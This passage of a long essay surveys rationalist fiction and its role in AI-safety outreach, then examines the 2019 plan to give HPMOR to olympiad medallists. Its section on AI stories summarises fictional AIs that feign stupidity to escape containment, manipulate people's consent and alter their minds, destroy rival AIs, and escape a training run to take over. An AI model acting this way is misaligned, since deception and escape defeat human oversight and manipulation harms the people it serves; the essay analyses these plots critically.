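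The longest-lasting project may be *Rationally Writing* (2016), a podcast that Wales presents with Daystar Eld and that had reached 73 episodes by 2026. Eld, who wrote *Pokémon: The Origin of Species* under that pen name, is one of the genre's writers who aim to teach. In an author's note reproduced on BookWyrm, he names HPMOR as his main inspiration and says that much of the science, especially the psychology, comes from real research, though he admits that he can't explain how a Poké Ball works.

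Authors also had a financial reason to entertain their readers. Many writers on Royal Road sell early access to chapters through Patreon, a subscription site. Yudkowsky had also offered readers faster chapters in return for money, but he was raising it for MIRI. A serial writer who needs subscribers every month has to keep them wanting the next chapter, whether or not they learn anything. Conventional publishers have taken an interest too. Sam Hughes, another author on BookWyrm's list, made his traditional publishing debut in 2025, when Ballantine Books released *There Is No Antimemetics Division*.

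### What fans complain about

Some of the sharpest criticism of rational fiction comes from people who read a lot of it. Fanlore collects complaints that the stories overvalue logic and neglect feeling, and that the community is condescending and quick to call characters, or people, stupid. Defenders of the genre concede that the first is a common failure and say writers should avoid it. Fanlore cites Yudkowsky among those who admitted both problems, and he took part in a discussion about reducing negativity on r/rational, but others denied that the community was snobbish.

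The lecturing in HPMOR had irritated readers since 2010. Separating rational fiction from rationalist fiction partly answers that complaint, because an author can keep the clever plot and drop the lessons, but the lessons were supposed to make readers better at thinking.

Another complaint is that the stories are power fantasies in which the clever hero always wins. Capable villains weaken this complaint, as do heroes who fail repeatedly, such as Zorian. But the Reddit forum's definition calls for an intelligent solution at the climax, so a story whose hero reasons well and still loses fits it poorly. Yudkowsky thinks people may do their best with AI and still fail, and the genre's usual ending prepares readers poorly for that.

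Doof Media's *Principles of Charitable Reading* answers another objection, that HPMOR's Harry is merely Yudkowsky's idealised picture of himself. It argues that readers who expect this will be annoyed by Harry and miss the clues to what is really going on, while those who assume that the author is a genius and that everything is intentional will enjoy the book much more. This is reasonable advice for enjoying a novel, but using it to judge one resembles Hermione's mistake in the 2-4-6 task, since a reader who takes every flaw as deliberate can never discover that the author made an error.

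### Whether the genre recruits

LessWrong's surveys, which contain the best evidence, suggest that fiction other than HPMOR brought few people to the site. Only about 1% of respondents had found it through other fiction, compared with more than a fifth through HPMOR. These figures may slightly understate the influence of *Unsong*, because someone who found LessWrong through it might have named Alexander's blog instead. No published survey appears to have asked r/rational's readers whether they went on to LessWrong or to work on AI safety.

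People seem to have moved mostly in the other direction, from the rationalist community to the fiction. Fanlore says that many of the genre's early supporters came from LessWrong, as Alicorn and Alexander did. Daystar Eld and Wales devoted an episode to *Animorphs: The Reckoning* with its author, Duncan Sabien, who had also taught at CFAR. One man who commented under Yudkowsky's 2009 post, for example, had followed Yudkowsky's writing since before LessWrong existed, and in November 2012 he began a novel called *Judge on a Boat*, using the site for ideas. Another commenter, a newcomer named Dave, warmly recommended the novel. He had discovered rationality through HPMOR and had been studying it for a couple of months.

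Rational fiction may also matter because it keeps people interested. HPMOR's readers often waited months for a chapter, and the story ended in March 2015. Other stories gave them a reason to stay among people who discussed LessWrong's ideas. The fandom has also stayed connected to the rationalist community. In November 2024 LessWrong still listed r/rational among the rationalist forums on Reddit, and Eld and Wales have recorded an episode about utopian fiction before an audience at LessOnline, a rationalist festival for writers. Nobody knows how many people would have drifted away without the fiction.

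HPMOR's lead over the rest has several possible explanations. It used the most popular setting and included its author's invitations to LessWrong, CFAR and MIRI. There was no reason for *Mother of Learning* or *Worm* to include such invitations. Later authors also wrote for an audience that HPMOR had gathered, so many of the readers most likely to join had already joined. These explanations suggest that clever characters and consistent magic alone were not enough to bring people to AI safety.

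In *Hero Licensing*, a sceptic named Pat asks Yudkowsky what the average story with a rational character does for its readers' skills. Yudkowsky replies that he isn't trying to write an average story, and points to the scientists and engineers whom Robert Heinlein's science fiction inspired. That may be a good answer for an author starting a book, but it leaves Pat's question open for other authors' books. Yudkowsky's best evidence that such stories can matter is his own experience. He read van Vogt as a child, and he says the books affected his thinking in ways he didn't notice until years later, so a survey taken before then would have missed those effects.

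## Stories that argue about AI directly

Some fiction from the same circle as HPMOR argues about AI openly. HPMOR itself only alludes to the problem, through the mirror and the Unbreakable Vow, so a reader could finish it without learning that its author was worried about AI. Yudkowsky wrote some of the more direct stories before HPMOR, and later authors made the AI a main character or even the narrator.

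### "That Alien Message"

Yudkowsky published the short story *That Alien Message* on 22 May 2008. It is set on an Earth where the average IQ is 140 and one person in a thousand is as gifted as Einstein. One night the stars start to change, one each second, and each becomes either 256 times brighter or 256 times dimmer. People treat the changes as a string of bits, and almost every clever person on Earth starts working on it.

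After five hours they notice that the string roughly repeats itself, as the rows of a picture would. The stars stop after about six weeks. They have sent 32 × 512 × 256 = 4,194,304 bits, or half a megabyte, which is less than an ordinary phone photo. A second picture arrives ten years later and a third ten years after that. By then physicists have worked out many of the laws of the universe in the pictures, which has more dimensions than ours, and the fifth picture looks almost exactly as they expect.

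The senders turn out to be slow and rather dim, and humanity is a simulation running on their computer. The humans pretend to be stupid, talk the aliens into giving them internet access, and read alien physics papers. They then pay an unsuspecting alien to mix some vials that arrive in the post, which produces tiny machines that the humans control. All this takes half a billion years for the humans and three days for the aliens. At that ratio, the ten years between pictures are about five thousandths of a second to the aliens, so the pictures could be successive frames of a video.

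Readers have been in the AI's position all along, and from there they have worked out why it would hide its abilities and why locking it in a computer might not contain it.

Halfway through, Yudkowsky interrupts the story to state its moral, that a mind could learn much more from a little data than people assume. Each new bit can be expected to rule out at most half of the remaining probability, so *n* bits could in principle pick out one possibility from 2ⁿ. Human science comes nowhere near that limit. He claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have thought of general relativity by the third frame, though perhaps not as its leading hypothesis.

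The limit Yudkowsky describes applies to a reasoner with infinite computing power, so it has little bearing on any machine that anyone could build. The apple is also a weak example, because near the Earth's surface general relativity differs from Newton's theory by about one part in a billion. No webcam could detect that, so the frames could never favour Einstein. Yudkowsky allows for this in his wording, but a mind that wants to act on a hypothesis has to test it. Even the humans in his story learn a great deal from the aliens' experiments.

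Dozens of later posts on LessWrong and the EA Forum link to the story, and the video channel Rational Animations adapted it as *That Alien Message* in 2024, sixteen years after it appeared. People already in the community clearly found it useful for explaining their position, but it is unknown how many outsiders it persuaded.

### *Three Worlds Collide*

In *Three Worlds Collide* (Yudkowsky, 2009), a human spaceship meets two alien species. The Babyeaters eat most of their own children and consider it the height of morality. The Super Happy People are far more powerful than humanity and want to abolish suffering, including in humans, whose minds they would alter to do it. All three species can reason and do science, but none can argue the others out of their values.

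The novella contains no AI, and its first chapter, *The Baby-Eating Aliens (1/8)*, describes its future as an impossible outcome "where AI never worked". But it dramatises a step in Yudkowsky's argument about AI, which is that an intelligent mind need not share human morality. The Super Happy People are also kind, so the story illustrates how a powerful mind could be dangerous without being malicious.

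Yudkowsky wrote two endings for *Three Worlds Collide*. In the "Normal Ending" humanity accepts the alterations, while in the "True Ending" the crew blow up a star to cut the aliens off from the rest of humanity, killing billions of people. According to All The Tropes' *Three Worlds Collide/Analysis*, one of the most common reactions was that the Normal Ending was better, which the analysis treats as a failure of the story because Yudkowsky meant readers to prefer the True Ending. On the story's contents page, Yudkowsky says that he wrote it to illustrate points about the nature of morality, and that it proved "widely popular and widely criticized".

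The story reached people outside LessWrong. While it was still being serialized, the science fiction novelist Peter Watts praised it in a blog post, *In Praise of Baby-Eating*, and was struck that something so absurd could have such a technical purpose. In a later discussion, *Seq Rerun The Baby-Eating Aliens (1/8)*, one reader recalls first finding LessWrong through a link to the story, probably on TV Tropes, and wonders how many others came the same way. The site's surveys suggest that few people found it that way.

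### *Friendship is Optimal*

In November 2012 a LessWrong user called Iceman published *Friendship is Optimal* on FIMFiction, a site for *My Little Pony* fan fiction. Like HPMOR, it used a popular setting whose fans had mostly never heard of LessWrong. In the release notice on LessWrong, Iceman thanked the site's users for helping to edit the story.

The plot, as TV Tropes' *Friendship is Optimal* describes it, begins when the toy company Hasbro commissions an online pony game. Hanna, who runs the studio and is a leading expert on AI, builds an AI to run it in the character of the cartoon's ruler, Princess Celestia. Readers call it CelestAI. Hanna gives it one goal, to satisfy everybody's values through friendship and ponies. Put as mathematics, which the story doesn't do, CelestAI tries to make this sum as large as possible:

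*V* = *v*₁ + *v*₂ + … + *v*ₙ

Each *v* stands for how fully one human's values are satisfied. CelestAI may raise it only through friendship and ponies, and needs a person's consent to move them permanently into the game or to alter their mind once they are there. Anything that does not meet CelestAI's programmed definition of a human is left out of the sum, so CelestAI has no reason to protect it.

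CelestAI starts by giving each player a private version of the game world, with characters designed to suit that player. It steers what players do with points and badges, which are worthless but appeal to people because they like to see numbers rise. These changes raise *V* a little, but players still fall ill, grow old and log off.

CelestAI therefore invents uploading, which copies a person's mind into the game and destroys the body. An uploaded person doesn't age, and CelestAI can see exactly how their mind works, so it can satisfy them more fully and for much longer. Many of the first people to upload are terminally ill.

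CelestAI still needs everyone's consent and may not coerce them. But the definition of coercion it was given doesn't cover arranging events so that a person will say yes, and the person need not be sober or well informed. It gets David, a lonely student, to agree by playing on his failures at dating. Lars, an executive who joined the project for the money, agrees after it serves him a virtual beer that gets him drunk, perhaps by putting real alcohol into his blood.

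Other programmers are building AIs, and one of these AIs is about to release a plague that would twist every human face into a smile. CelestAI destroys that AI. It also deletes Hanna's research from every server it can find and persuades people who understand the research to upload. A hostile rival could kill humans counted in *V*, so CelestAI protects *V* by removing rivals. Alignment researchers use the term instrumental convergence for the idea that very different goals all give a machine reason to gather resources and prevent interference.

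Uploading also lets CelestAI change what people want. Lars, now a pony called Hoppy Times, hates his first month in the game. He then learns that CelestAI could have made him enjoy being a pony, but that he would have refused if it had offered at the start. He asks why it didn't arrange things so that he would come to want the change himself, and realises that it had used the miserable month to do this.

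As people leave, nobody is left to do unpleasant but necessary jobs, so life outside gets worse and more people decide to go. The last man on Earth dies without giving in. With no human left there to satisfy, CelestAI turns the planet into computer hardware to run the game, then moves on to other stars. It uploads one alien species because they fit its definition of a human, and breaks down others for raw material.

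CelestAI never malfunctions or disobeys. Hanna got the machine she wanted, one that pleases its customers and bears nobody any ill will. Her mistakes were in how she defined "human" and "consent", and in leaving everything else out.

### Whether the ending is happy

In *MLP*, a review of the cartoon, Gwern reports that the story split readers "rather impressively evenly" between those who saw a utopia and those who saw a horrifying dystopia, though he gives no count. He says the typical reaction is that the game would be hell but still better than the world we have. According to TV Tropes, some readers had to be told that Iceman meant the story as cosmic horror.

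Readers disagree about the ending largely because they compare it with different things. It is clearly attractive compared with the present world, since everyone in the game is healthy, has friends and can live for as long as they like. It looks better still compared with other AI disasters. *Friendship is Optimal*, a post on a discussion site for the Eldraeverse, another science fiction setting, calls the humans in the story absurdly lucky among all the people who tinker with building such minds. But the ending is terrible compared with what a well-designed AI could have done, because CelestAI has wiped out other civilisations and humanity can never leave.

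Readers also differ over what makes a life go well. Someone who thinks it is a matter of getting what you want will find little wrong with Lars's life, since he spends his time drinking and having sex and would not choose to go back. Readers who care how he came to want those things will say that CelestAI replaced him with a more easily pleased pony. It also matters whether an uploaded copy is the same person, because if it isn't, the story describes the killing of almost everyone on Earth, with their permission.

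The ambiguity makes *Friendship is Optimal* a better story but a less reliable warning. According to TV Tropes, Iceman wrote it partly to draw attention to AI safety. A reader who finishes the story wanting to move to Equestria has understood how CelestAI works, but may well conclude that getting an AI's goal slightly wrong would be fine. As with *Three Worlds Collide*, much of the audience took the side the author was arguing against.

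Iceman, too, came to doubt the story as a guide to real AI. *Friendship is Optimal is Science Fiction* (2023), a FIMFiction blog post that appears to be Iceman's, argues that nothing anyone has built looks like CelestAI. Neither the Go program AlphaGo nor the GPT language models have a utility function, a single score for outcomes that the machine tries to maximise. The post compares MIRI's picture of AI to a "cinematic universe", the shared fictional world of a series of films. In *All of iceman's Comments + Replies* on LessWrong, Iceman similarly argues that systems trained on data show no sign of suddenly improving themselves or turning on their makers.

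One reply there is that nobody should have expected this yet, because runaway self-improvement could only begin once an AI could develop its own software without close help from a skilled programmer. The blog post's claim that none of these systems is an agent is now out of date, since companies sell AI agents that carry out long tasks by themselves. Its point about goals has held up better, because developers train today's models on enormous numbers of examples and no one writes a sentence like Hanna's into them.

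### AI as narrator, suspect and pupil

Max Harms, who later worked on alignment at MIRI, wrote the novel *Crystal Society* (2016) about a robot called Socrates whose mind is made up of separate AIs. Each has its own goal, and they bargain over what the body does next. The narrator is the AI that wants to understand human beings and be adored by them. She is often charming, and readers can see each time that she does it because it works. People talking to Socrates can't see her motive, and anyone trying to judge an AI by its conversation is in roughly the same position.

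In *Red Heart* (2025), a spy thriller set in a secret Chinese AI project, Harms turned to corrigibility, the property of an AI that lets its makers correct it or switch it off. He had argued in his research for making this an AI's only goal. CelestAI shows why that might appeal, since Hanna's mistake would have posed little danger if someone could have stopped CelestAI and fixed its definition of "human". But a perfectly obedient machine does what its controllers want, so it matters who they are, and Harms's setting makes that hard to ignore.

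Gwern's *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* (2022) begins with an ordinary training run at a large technology company. The program has read much of the internet, including people's speculation about an AI that turns the world into paperclips. It considers the possibility that it is that AI, concludes that acting like it would bring an enormous reward, and escapes. Gwern links the steps to published machine learning research, so a sceptical reader can check whether each has some basis. His AI starts as a trained network with no clearly defined goal, which partly answers the complaint Iceman made a year later.

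References for each step don't make the whole sequence likely. If a plot needs ten things to happen and each has, say, an 80% chance, all ten will happen about 11% of the time. A defender can fairly answer that a takeover might happen in many other ways and that Gwern had to choose one. But the case then depends on how many ways there are and how likely each is, which the story can't establish.

*Project Lawful*, also known as planecrash, is by far the longest of these works, at well over a million words. Yudkowsky began it in 2021 with a co-author who writes as lintamande, and they took turns posting as their characters. Keltham, a young man from a world much better at reasoning than ours, dies in a plane crash and wakes in Cheliax, a fantasy country openly allied with Hell. The government hides the alliance from him while he teaches its brightest students subjects including decision theory,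 the study of how an agent should choose.

One lesson concerns two people who must agree on how to divide 12 coins or get nothing. Suppose six each is fair, but the person proposing the split demands seven. Always accepting rewards greed, while always refusing leaves both with nothing whenever two honest people disagree about what is fair. Keltham's people accept with a probability slightly below 6/7. The proposer can expect slightly less than 7 × 6/7 = 6 coins, so demanding more than a fair share lowers the expected gain, yet most deals still go through. They would accept a demand for nine with a probability slightly below 6/9.

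Readers can check this arithmetic, like Harry's sums about wizard genes, without trusting the plot. The serial also includes a list of principles for building a corrigible AI. By June 2022 Yudkowsky was treating LessWrong's users as colleagues, and that month he challenged them to write their own lists before he showed them his. Newcomers are unlikely to start with this serial, because it runs to a million words and deals with economics and Hell.

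### Generalising from fictional evidence

Yudkowsky had already written the best-known case against using stories in this way. In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, a 2007 essay that became part of the Sequences, he complains that when he mentions advanced AI, people immediately bring up *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Isaac Asimov's robots. He thinks that using these stories as a starting point does harm even though people don't believe they are true.

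Yudkowsky argues that storytellers choose events because they are exciting, which is a poor way to find out what will happen. He borrows Nick Bostrom's example that nobody makes films in which humanity suddenly goes extinct without warning, because they would be no fun to watch. Correcting for such distortions isn't enough, because a story has to settle on one version of events and can't spread its confidence over many, as a forecast would. Yudkowsky parodies a story written like a forecast, in which the hero's weapon is a titanium sword with 30% probability and a crowbar with 20%. People also tend to reason by adjusting a vivid scene once they have it in mind, so a discussion that begins with a film about killer robots will stay too close to it even if everyone agrees that the film is silly.

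Seven months later, Yudkowsky published "That Alien Message". All the essay's criticisms apply to it. He admits in the text that he made AI hardware melt in his imaginary world because the plot needed humans. When a commenter objected that the Babyeaters could not have evolved as described, he conceded that he had needed baby-eating aliens for his story and had invented the explanation afterwards. In the Sequences, he uses writing the conclusion first and the reasons second as a standard example of bad reasoning.

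The usual defence of these stories is that a story can illustrate an argument without being evidence for it. "That Alien Message" fits this defence best, because Yudkowsky states his claim about data separately, so a reader can reject it and still enjoy the story. *Friendship is Optimal* fits less well, because Iceman leaves readers to draw the moral and about half of them seem to draw one that Iceman did not intend.

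A story can also serve as a counterexample. Suppose someone says that an AI would be safe if it wanted to satisfy people's values and had to ask their permission. One coherent story in which such an AI ends the human species would show that the rule doesn't guarantee safety, though it would give no reason to think the disaster likely. The story does have to be coherent, and an author can cheat on that too. TV Tropes describes CelestAI's tiny robots as unrealistic, though it attributes most of the AI's success to its speed and grasp of psychology.

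Others would say that people will reason from stories whatever anyone tells them, so someone should supply better ones. A comment on the EA Forum's page for the animated version of *That Alien Message* takes up this idea. The commenter contrasts people who test a general model against many stories with people who carry "a little bag of stories" and act out whichever most resembles the present. The commenter suggests that Yudkowsky may have been writing partly for the second group but would not have wanted LessWrong's readers to take the story that way. This is a practical case for the fiction, but it accepts reasoning from stories. A writer who gets someone to think of CelestAI instead of *The Terminator* may improve their opinions about AI without changing how they form them.

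### Testing AI stories on readers

Psychologists have found that stories shift beliefs slightly on average, but no published experiment appears to have measured what people think about AI after reading any of the stories above.

*Existential Risk Narratives about AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), the closest recent work, reports three survey experiments with 10,800 people in total. Participants saw news headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, its present harms, or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms, which remained the greater worry. A brief message can therefore change opinion on AI risk, at least for the length of a survey. But unlike a story, a headline has no characters or plot and takes only seconds to read.

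In a survey published in 2018, Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter found that Americans who had watched more films about frightening armed machines were more opposed to autonomous weapons. The films may not have caused this opposition, since people choose what they watch, and those who already disliked such weapons may have remembered the films better.

An experiment on *Friendship is Optimal* would be cheap compared with most AI research. Researchers could randomly assign people to read the story, an essay making the same argument, or an unrelated story about ponies, then question them again some months later. They would need to look at individual changes as well as the average. If half of the readers became ten points more worried about AI and half became ten points less worried, the average would stay the same and the story would seem to have had no effect.

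## The 2019 plan to give the book to olympiad medallists

In 2019 Mikhail Yagudin applied on behalf of a group called EA Russia for $28,000 to print copies of HPMOR for the medallists of two school mathematics contests, the European Girls' Mathematical Olympiad (EGMO) in Kyiv in April 2019 and the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) in St Petersburg in 2020. He expected to reach about 200 students at EGMO and 450 at the IMO, at about $43 each. The organisers of both contests had agreed to hand out the books as prizes if he found a sponsor, and he planned to add a leaflet from CFAR.

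Yagudin applied to the Long-Term Future Fund, which collects donations from effective altruists to improve humanity's long-term prospects. A committee of managers recommends how to spend the money, and the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), the charity that ran the fund, had to approve each recommendation.

A private donor paid for the books, although people often say that the fund did. According to the Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019), the donor stepped in before CEA had decided. The $28,000 is not part of the $875,150 that the fund distributed to 21 recipients in that round. But the fund's managers had publicly recommended the grant, and one of them, Oliver Habryka, had explained why at length.

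Habryka ran LessWrong, and CFAR gave the site operational support. In the same set of write-ups, he recommended $150,000 for CFAR and disclosed that this arrangement technically made him its employee. He did not repeat the disclosure in his case for the books, although CFAR was to produce the leaflet and many of the story's readers ended up on LessWrong.

### Habryka's case

Habryka divided the decision into three questions: how reading HPMOR affects people, whether olympiad students are good people to give it to, and whether Yagudin's team could carry out the plan.

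Habryka's main evidence for the book's effects was that a substantial number of the top people in his community had joined through HPMOR and credited it with much of their approach to their work. They included some of that round's grant recipients and some members of the committee awarding the grants. The surveys of LessWrong users and of people working on the long-term future make this easy to believe. But Habryka gave no figures, and people who had read the story and were indifferent to it were unlikely to be on the committee.

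Habryka thought the book worked because it shows scientific reasoning from the inside and because its solvable mysteries get readers used to treating the world as something they can understand. He also pointed to characters who care about humanity's long-term future and act on that concern. He did not address criticisms of the story's science, such as su3su2u1's.

Habryka thought olympiads selected strongly for intelligence and weakly for conscientiousness and creativity. The students were young enough to change course, since most had not yet chosen a university. He had been to several events run by SPARC, a summer camp for mathematically gifted teenagers, and found the participants altruistic, ambitious and keen to improve their thinking. He thought they were at least somewhat representative of olympiad students. But the SPARC participants had chosen to spend part of a summer on their reasoning,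 so they were probably more receptive to HPMOR than most medallists.

In the EA Forum discussion that followed, Yagudin cited a 2018 study by Agarwal and Gaule. It found that IMO gold medallists were 50 times more likely to win a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, than PhD graduates of the top ten American mathematics programmes. The IMO clearly finds exceptional mathematicians, but gold medallists are a small minority of the students Yagudin hoped to reach. Their later success in mathematics also does not show that a novel would get any of them to work on AI.

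Habryka called the team the weakest link in the argument. He didn't know Yagudin and had received no strong endorsement of him. He was reassured that Yagudin was coordinating with SPARC, which also gave books like HPMOR to similar students, and with the people behind a crowdfunded Russian edition of the story. Mikhail Samin, who organised that edition, has since denied any coordination, and wrote in the discussion of *No one has the ball on 1500 Russian olympiad winners* in January 2025 that there was no connection to the grant. If Samin is right, part of what reassured Habryka about the team was false.

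Lack of experience was a reason for caution. Sempere (2021), in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, reviewed 23 of the fund's grants from this period and judged that 11 had done at least as well as expected. Recipients who had already done the kind of work they proposed were noticeably more successful. The published review doesn't mention the books.

### The objections

The longest criticism on the forum was that the grant felt right to the managers but lacked the evidence that effective altruism requires. The critic argued that if the aim was to interest medallists in the movement, introductory books about effective altruism were cheaper and more relevant, and a link to a Peter Singer talk would be free. If the aim was to teach reasoning, the critic thought mathematics olympiad winners needed it less than almost anyone.

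Yagudin answered that the organisers had read HPMOR themselves and would probably not have accepted one of the other books as a prize. His answer explains why he chose HPMOR, but not why giving it away was worth $28,000. On the point about reasoning, a supporter of the grant replied that he had known many students at Oxford who could calculate very well but could not apply the mathematics or say what they had done. Habryka, who had seen SPARC try to teach such skills, agreed that medallists often lacked them.

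The critic also asked why EA Russia had made promises to the organisers before it had any money. Yagudin replied that he had only asked whether they would want the books if he found a sponsor.

Another commenter thought the money should go on material that dealt with AI directly. The fund was already paying for some, including a $39,000 grant in the same round to Robert Miles, who makes YouTube videos about AI alignment. Sempere later estimated that the videos cost between 7 and 30 cents a view. At that rate, the price of one set of HPMOR would buy at least 140 views of a video that explains the problem openly. Watching a video takes minutes, while reading the novel takes dozens of hours, so the comparison depends on how many viewers or readers go on to do research. Sempere could not measure that for the videos, and nobody has measured it for the books.

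The LessWrong surveys suggest that roughly 3 to 17 of every thousand people who kept up with HPMOR became users of the site. If a third of the 650 students had finished the book and then joined at the same rate, the $28,000 would have brought in between 0.65 and 3.7 users, at $7,600 to $43,000 each. Olympiad students may be more receptive than the average reader, but people may be less receptive to a book they are handed than to one they sought out. Someone who thinks AI could end humanity would consider even $43,000 a low price for one good researcher, but many LessWrong users never work on AI.

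Several people who liked the idea worried about the size of the gift. HPMOR is about 2,000 pages long, and Yagudin planned to print it as four hardbacks, which one commenter estimated would weigh two kilograms. One suggestion was to give students a booklet of the first 17 chapters, which they might be more willing to try, like the one CFAR reportedly handed out at its workshops. Another was to split the story into six volumes and give away only the first few, with a note inviting readers to email for the rest.

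Habryka thought a full set would feel more like a real prize, and that asking students to send an email would lose more readers than the sight of four thick volumes. Students could also lend the books to friends. He had lent his own printed copy to at least five people, of whom perhaps one would have read the story from a link. He admitted the choice was close. Yagudin said there was no time to change the plan for EGMO, but he would consider the suggestions for the IMO.

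The dispute over reputation was harder to settle. Some people find HPMOR badly written or dislike fan fiction, and a student who felt that way might think less of effective altruism after being given the book. Habryka replied that the books would carry no significant sign of the movement, only a pamphlet about SPARC and its European counterpart, ESPR. He added that HPMOR was already fairly well known among olympiad students. That makes a scandal less likely but weakens the case for the gift, because some copies would go to people who had already read the story or decided not to.

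One commenter said that such a grant should be made privately or not at all, because announcing it was bad publicity however well people behaved on the forum. Bad publicity soon followed in *Let's use $30,000 dollars to give away (already freely available) Harry Potter*, a thread on a Reddit forum that mocks rationalists, which called the prize "laughably condescending" to people who understood mathematics better than its author did. One participant complained that the round's money could have gone to deworming or malaria programmes. Another pointed out that donors had a separate fund for global health and had deliberately chosen this one. Their choice answers the charge that the managers misused donations, but it doesn't show that the books were a good way to help the long-term future.

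A participant in the thread also corrected Habryka's claim that HPMOR was the most reviewed Harry Potter story on FanFiction.Net. *Rebuilding* had 37,308 reviews, against 34,692 for HPMOR.

### What happened to the books

The books did reach Kyiv. Myers (2019) spent a week doing computing work at the contest and attended its closing party on 12 April, which he describes in *Observations on EGMO 2019*. The organisers had many boxes of books and went round ticking countries off a list, giving each team leader four hardbacks for every medallist on the team. All four members of the British team had won medals, so their deputy leader received 16 volumes.

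Yagudin was answering critics on the forum around 10 April, two days before the party. He had presumably had the books printed by then.

Myers complained that a "mysterious entity" was trying to recruit medallists by giving them its movement's "foundational text". He thought it had ignored a known problem with heavy presents at olympiads, since some students had arrived with suitcases weighing 19.9 kg when their allowance was 20 kg. The British team's luggage turned out to be within the limit.

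Habryka had said in a clarification to his write-up that everyone who took part in the contests counted as a medallist, but EGMO lists only 112 medallists among the 196 contestants in Kyiv (19 gold, 37 silver and 56 bronze). If the organisers followed the procedure Myers describes, only those 112 students received a set. At Yagudin's estimate of $34 to $40 a set for EGMO, the sets cost between $3,800 and $4,500 in total. If a third of the medallists finished the book, and those readers joined LessWrong at the usual rate, the expected number of new users was between 0.1 and 0.6, and the most likely number was zero.

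The IMO would have been by far the larger part of the plan, since printing a set for every contestant in Kyiv would have used less than $8,000 of the $28,000. But the 2020 contest took place online because of the pandemic, so there was no closing party where contestants could collect a prize. Yagudin could still have posted the books to team leaders. It is not publicly known whether he did so or returned the unspent money to the donor. Some people have assumed that he must have returned most of it, in the mistaken belief that the IMO was cancelled.

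Nobody seems to have followed up with the students in Kyiv either. Habryka had said he would wait to see how the gift worked out before recommending books for other competitions. That required a way to hear from the students. The note with an email address, which a commenter had proposed for sending out the later volumes, would have given at least a minimum count of interested readers.

The contest in Kyiv was also an unusually good opportunity for an experiment. EGMO awards medals by score, so students just above the bronze boundary received the book, while those just below it, who were probably very similar in ability, did not. A researcher could have compared the two groups a few years later to see whether more of the medallists had gone into AI safety. With so few students near the boundary, the result would have been weak, but repeating the comparison at several contests could have produced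 the kind of evidence the critics wanted.

### Whether a prize can be advocacy

Habryka said on the forum that he wanted to help students think about the long-term future, give them some basic tools for reasoning and let them meet others with similar interests. He said he was not trying to recruit anyone, and thought it would be "actively bad" to try to persuade young high-school students to join effective altruism. He argued that the books on effective altruism that critics preferred would look like an attempt to draw students into a group, whereas the organisers liked HPMOR for its own sake. Another supporter said he would be content if readers thought independently and concluded that the movement had major flaws.

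This distinction has some merit. A student can ignore the book or leave it in a hotel room without disappointing anyone. The adults who gave it to her ran a mathematics contest and had no stake in what she did next. A course on effective altruism with a keen instructor would put more pressure on her, even if it were more open about its purpose.

But the plan was hard to separate from recruitment. According to Yagudin's application, the books would let effective altruists or rationalists make initial contact with about 650 gifted students. When critics complained that HPMOR had too little to do with effective altruism, Yagudin said he hoped the leaflet and the summer camps would make up for it. Habryka preferred mathematics contests to engineering ones partly because inspired readers could go on to SPARC and ESPR, which already existed. Habryka's main evidence that the book was valuable was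 that it had brought capable people into his own community.

One test of the distinction is whether the managers would have recommended the grant if HPMOR taught reasoning just as well but had never brought anyone into the movement. Habryka might have, since he valued the reasoning highly. But his only evidence that the book changed people's lives would have been his own opinion of it, and the managers would have had much less reason to prefer it to a good textbook on probability.

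Another difficulty is openness. Yagudin said he had not approached the organisers as an effective altruist because he was mindful of the risks to the movement's reputation. Habryka likewise pointed to the absence of the movement's name as a safeguard. Leaving out the name may have protected the movement, but it gave the students less information. The Ayn Rand Institute, by contrast, gives schools free copies of Rand's novels under its own name. A teenager who knows that a campaign has given her a novel can read it with that in mind, as she would a leaflet from a political party.

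Some supporters also had a less innocent reason for preferring an expensive gift. One argued that a printed copy creates a feeling of reciprocity, the urge to return a favour, which should encourage the student to read it. Salespeople exploit the same urge with free samples. This would be an odd way to get students to read a book on clear thinking, and those who reached chapter 7, "Reciprocation", might recognise the technique.

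A short printed note could have resolved much of this by saying who paid for the book, that its author works on the dangers of AI, and that the donors hoped some readers would take an interest in the subject. Leaving the note out gained very little unless the organisers would have refused to hand out the books with it, and in that case they were not agreeing to the whole plan.

### Camps and fellowships for teenagers

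The leaflet was meant to lead students from the novel to more intensive programs. SPARC, the Summer Program on Applied Rationality and Cognition, began in 2012 with the free week in Berkeley that Yudkowsky had advertised to HPMOR's readers that spring. It teaches subjects such as probability, game theory and cognitive science. ESPR, the European Summer Program on Rationality, runs a similar camp in Europe. Open Philanthropy has funded both.

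The Atlas Fellowship, which started in 2022, offered high-school students a free summer programme and scholarships of up to $50,000, more than the cost of Yagudin's whole plan. Its money came from Open Philanthropy and the FTX Future Fund, the charitable arm of a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed that November.

A camp can do things for a student that a book can't. Bright teenagers are often lonely at school, and a week with people who share their interests may give them friends for life. They can also argue with the instructors. If AI is as dangerous as the organisers believe, telling students about it before they choose a degree helps them as well as the field.

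The same features make it harder for her to say no. A student who doubts the argument about AI can close the book at home, but at camp she may have to disagree with admired adults and new friends while living alongside them. If an organisation has given her $50,000, she may feel obliged to share its views even if it attached no conditions. She may also accept the argument because she is flattered to be chosen as one of the few people able to help save the world, whether or not the argument is correct.

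Habryka recognised part of the problem. The Long-Term Future Fund published his view that people who try to change the direction of minors' lives must respect their autonomy and avoid social pressures they may not have learned to cope with. For the book prizes, he relied on the olympiad organisers, who had long experience of keeping students safe. He also passed on a warning from a colleague at CEA that sexual harassment or other harm could occur at a residential camp for aspiring AI safety researchers, as at any residential programme, and that dealing with it well takes skill.

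Ordinary safeguarding, such as background checks and a trusted adult to complain to, addresses that kind of harm. It does little to reduce the risk that a 16-year-old will adopt a whole worldview because the cleverest people she has ever met hold it. Universities, armies, churches and trading firms also court gifted teenagers, and people generally accept this when the recruiter is open about what it wants. SPARC and similar programmes can meet that standard by telling students and their parents who pays and why, and by inviting someone who rejects the case for AI risk to teach a class. A student who comes away unconvinced should also keep her friends and her scholarship.

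## The Russian printing and the olympiad winners who received it

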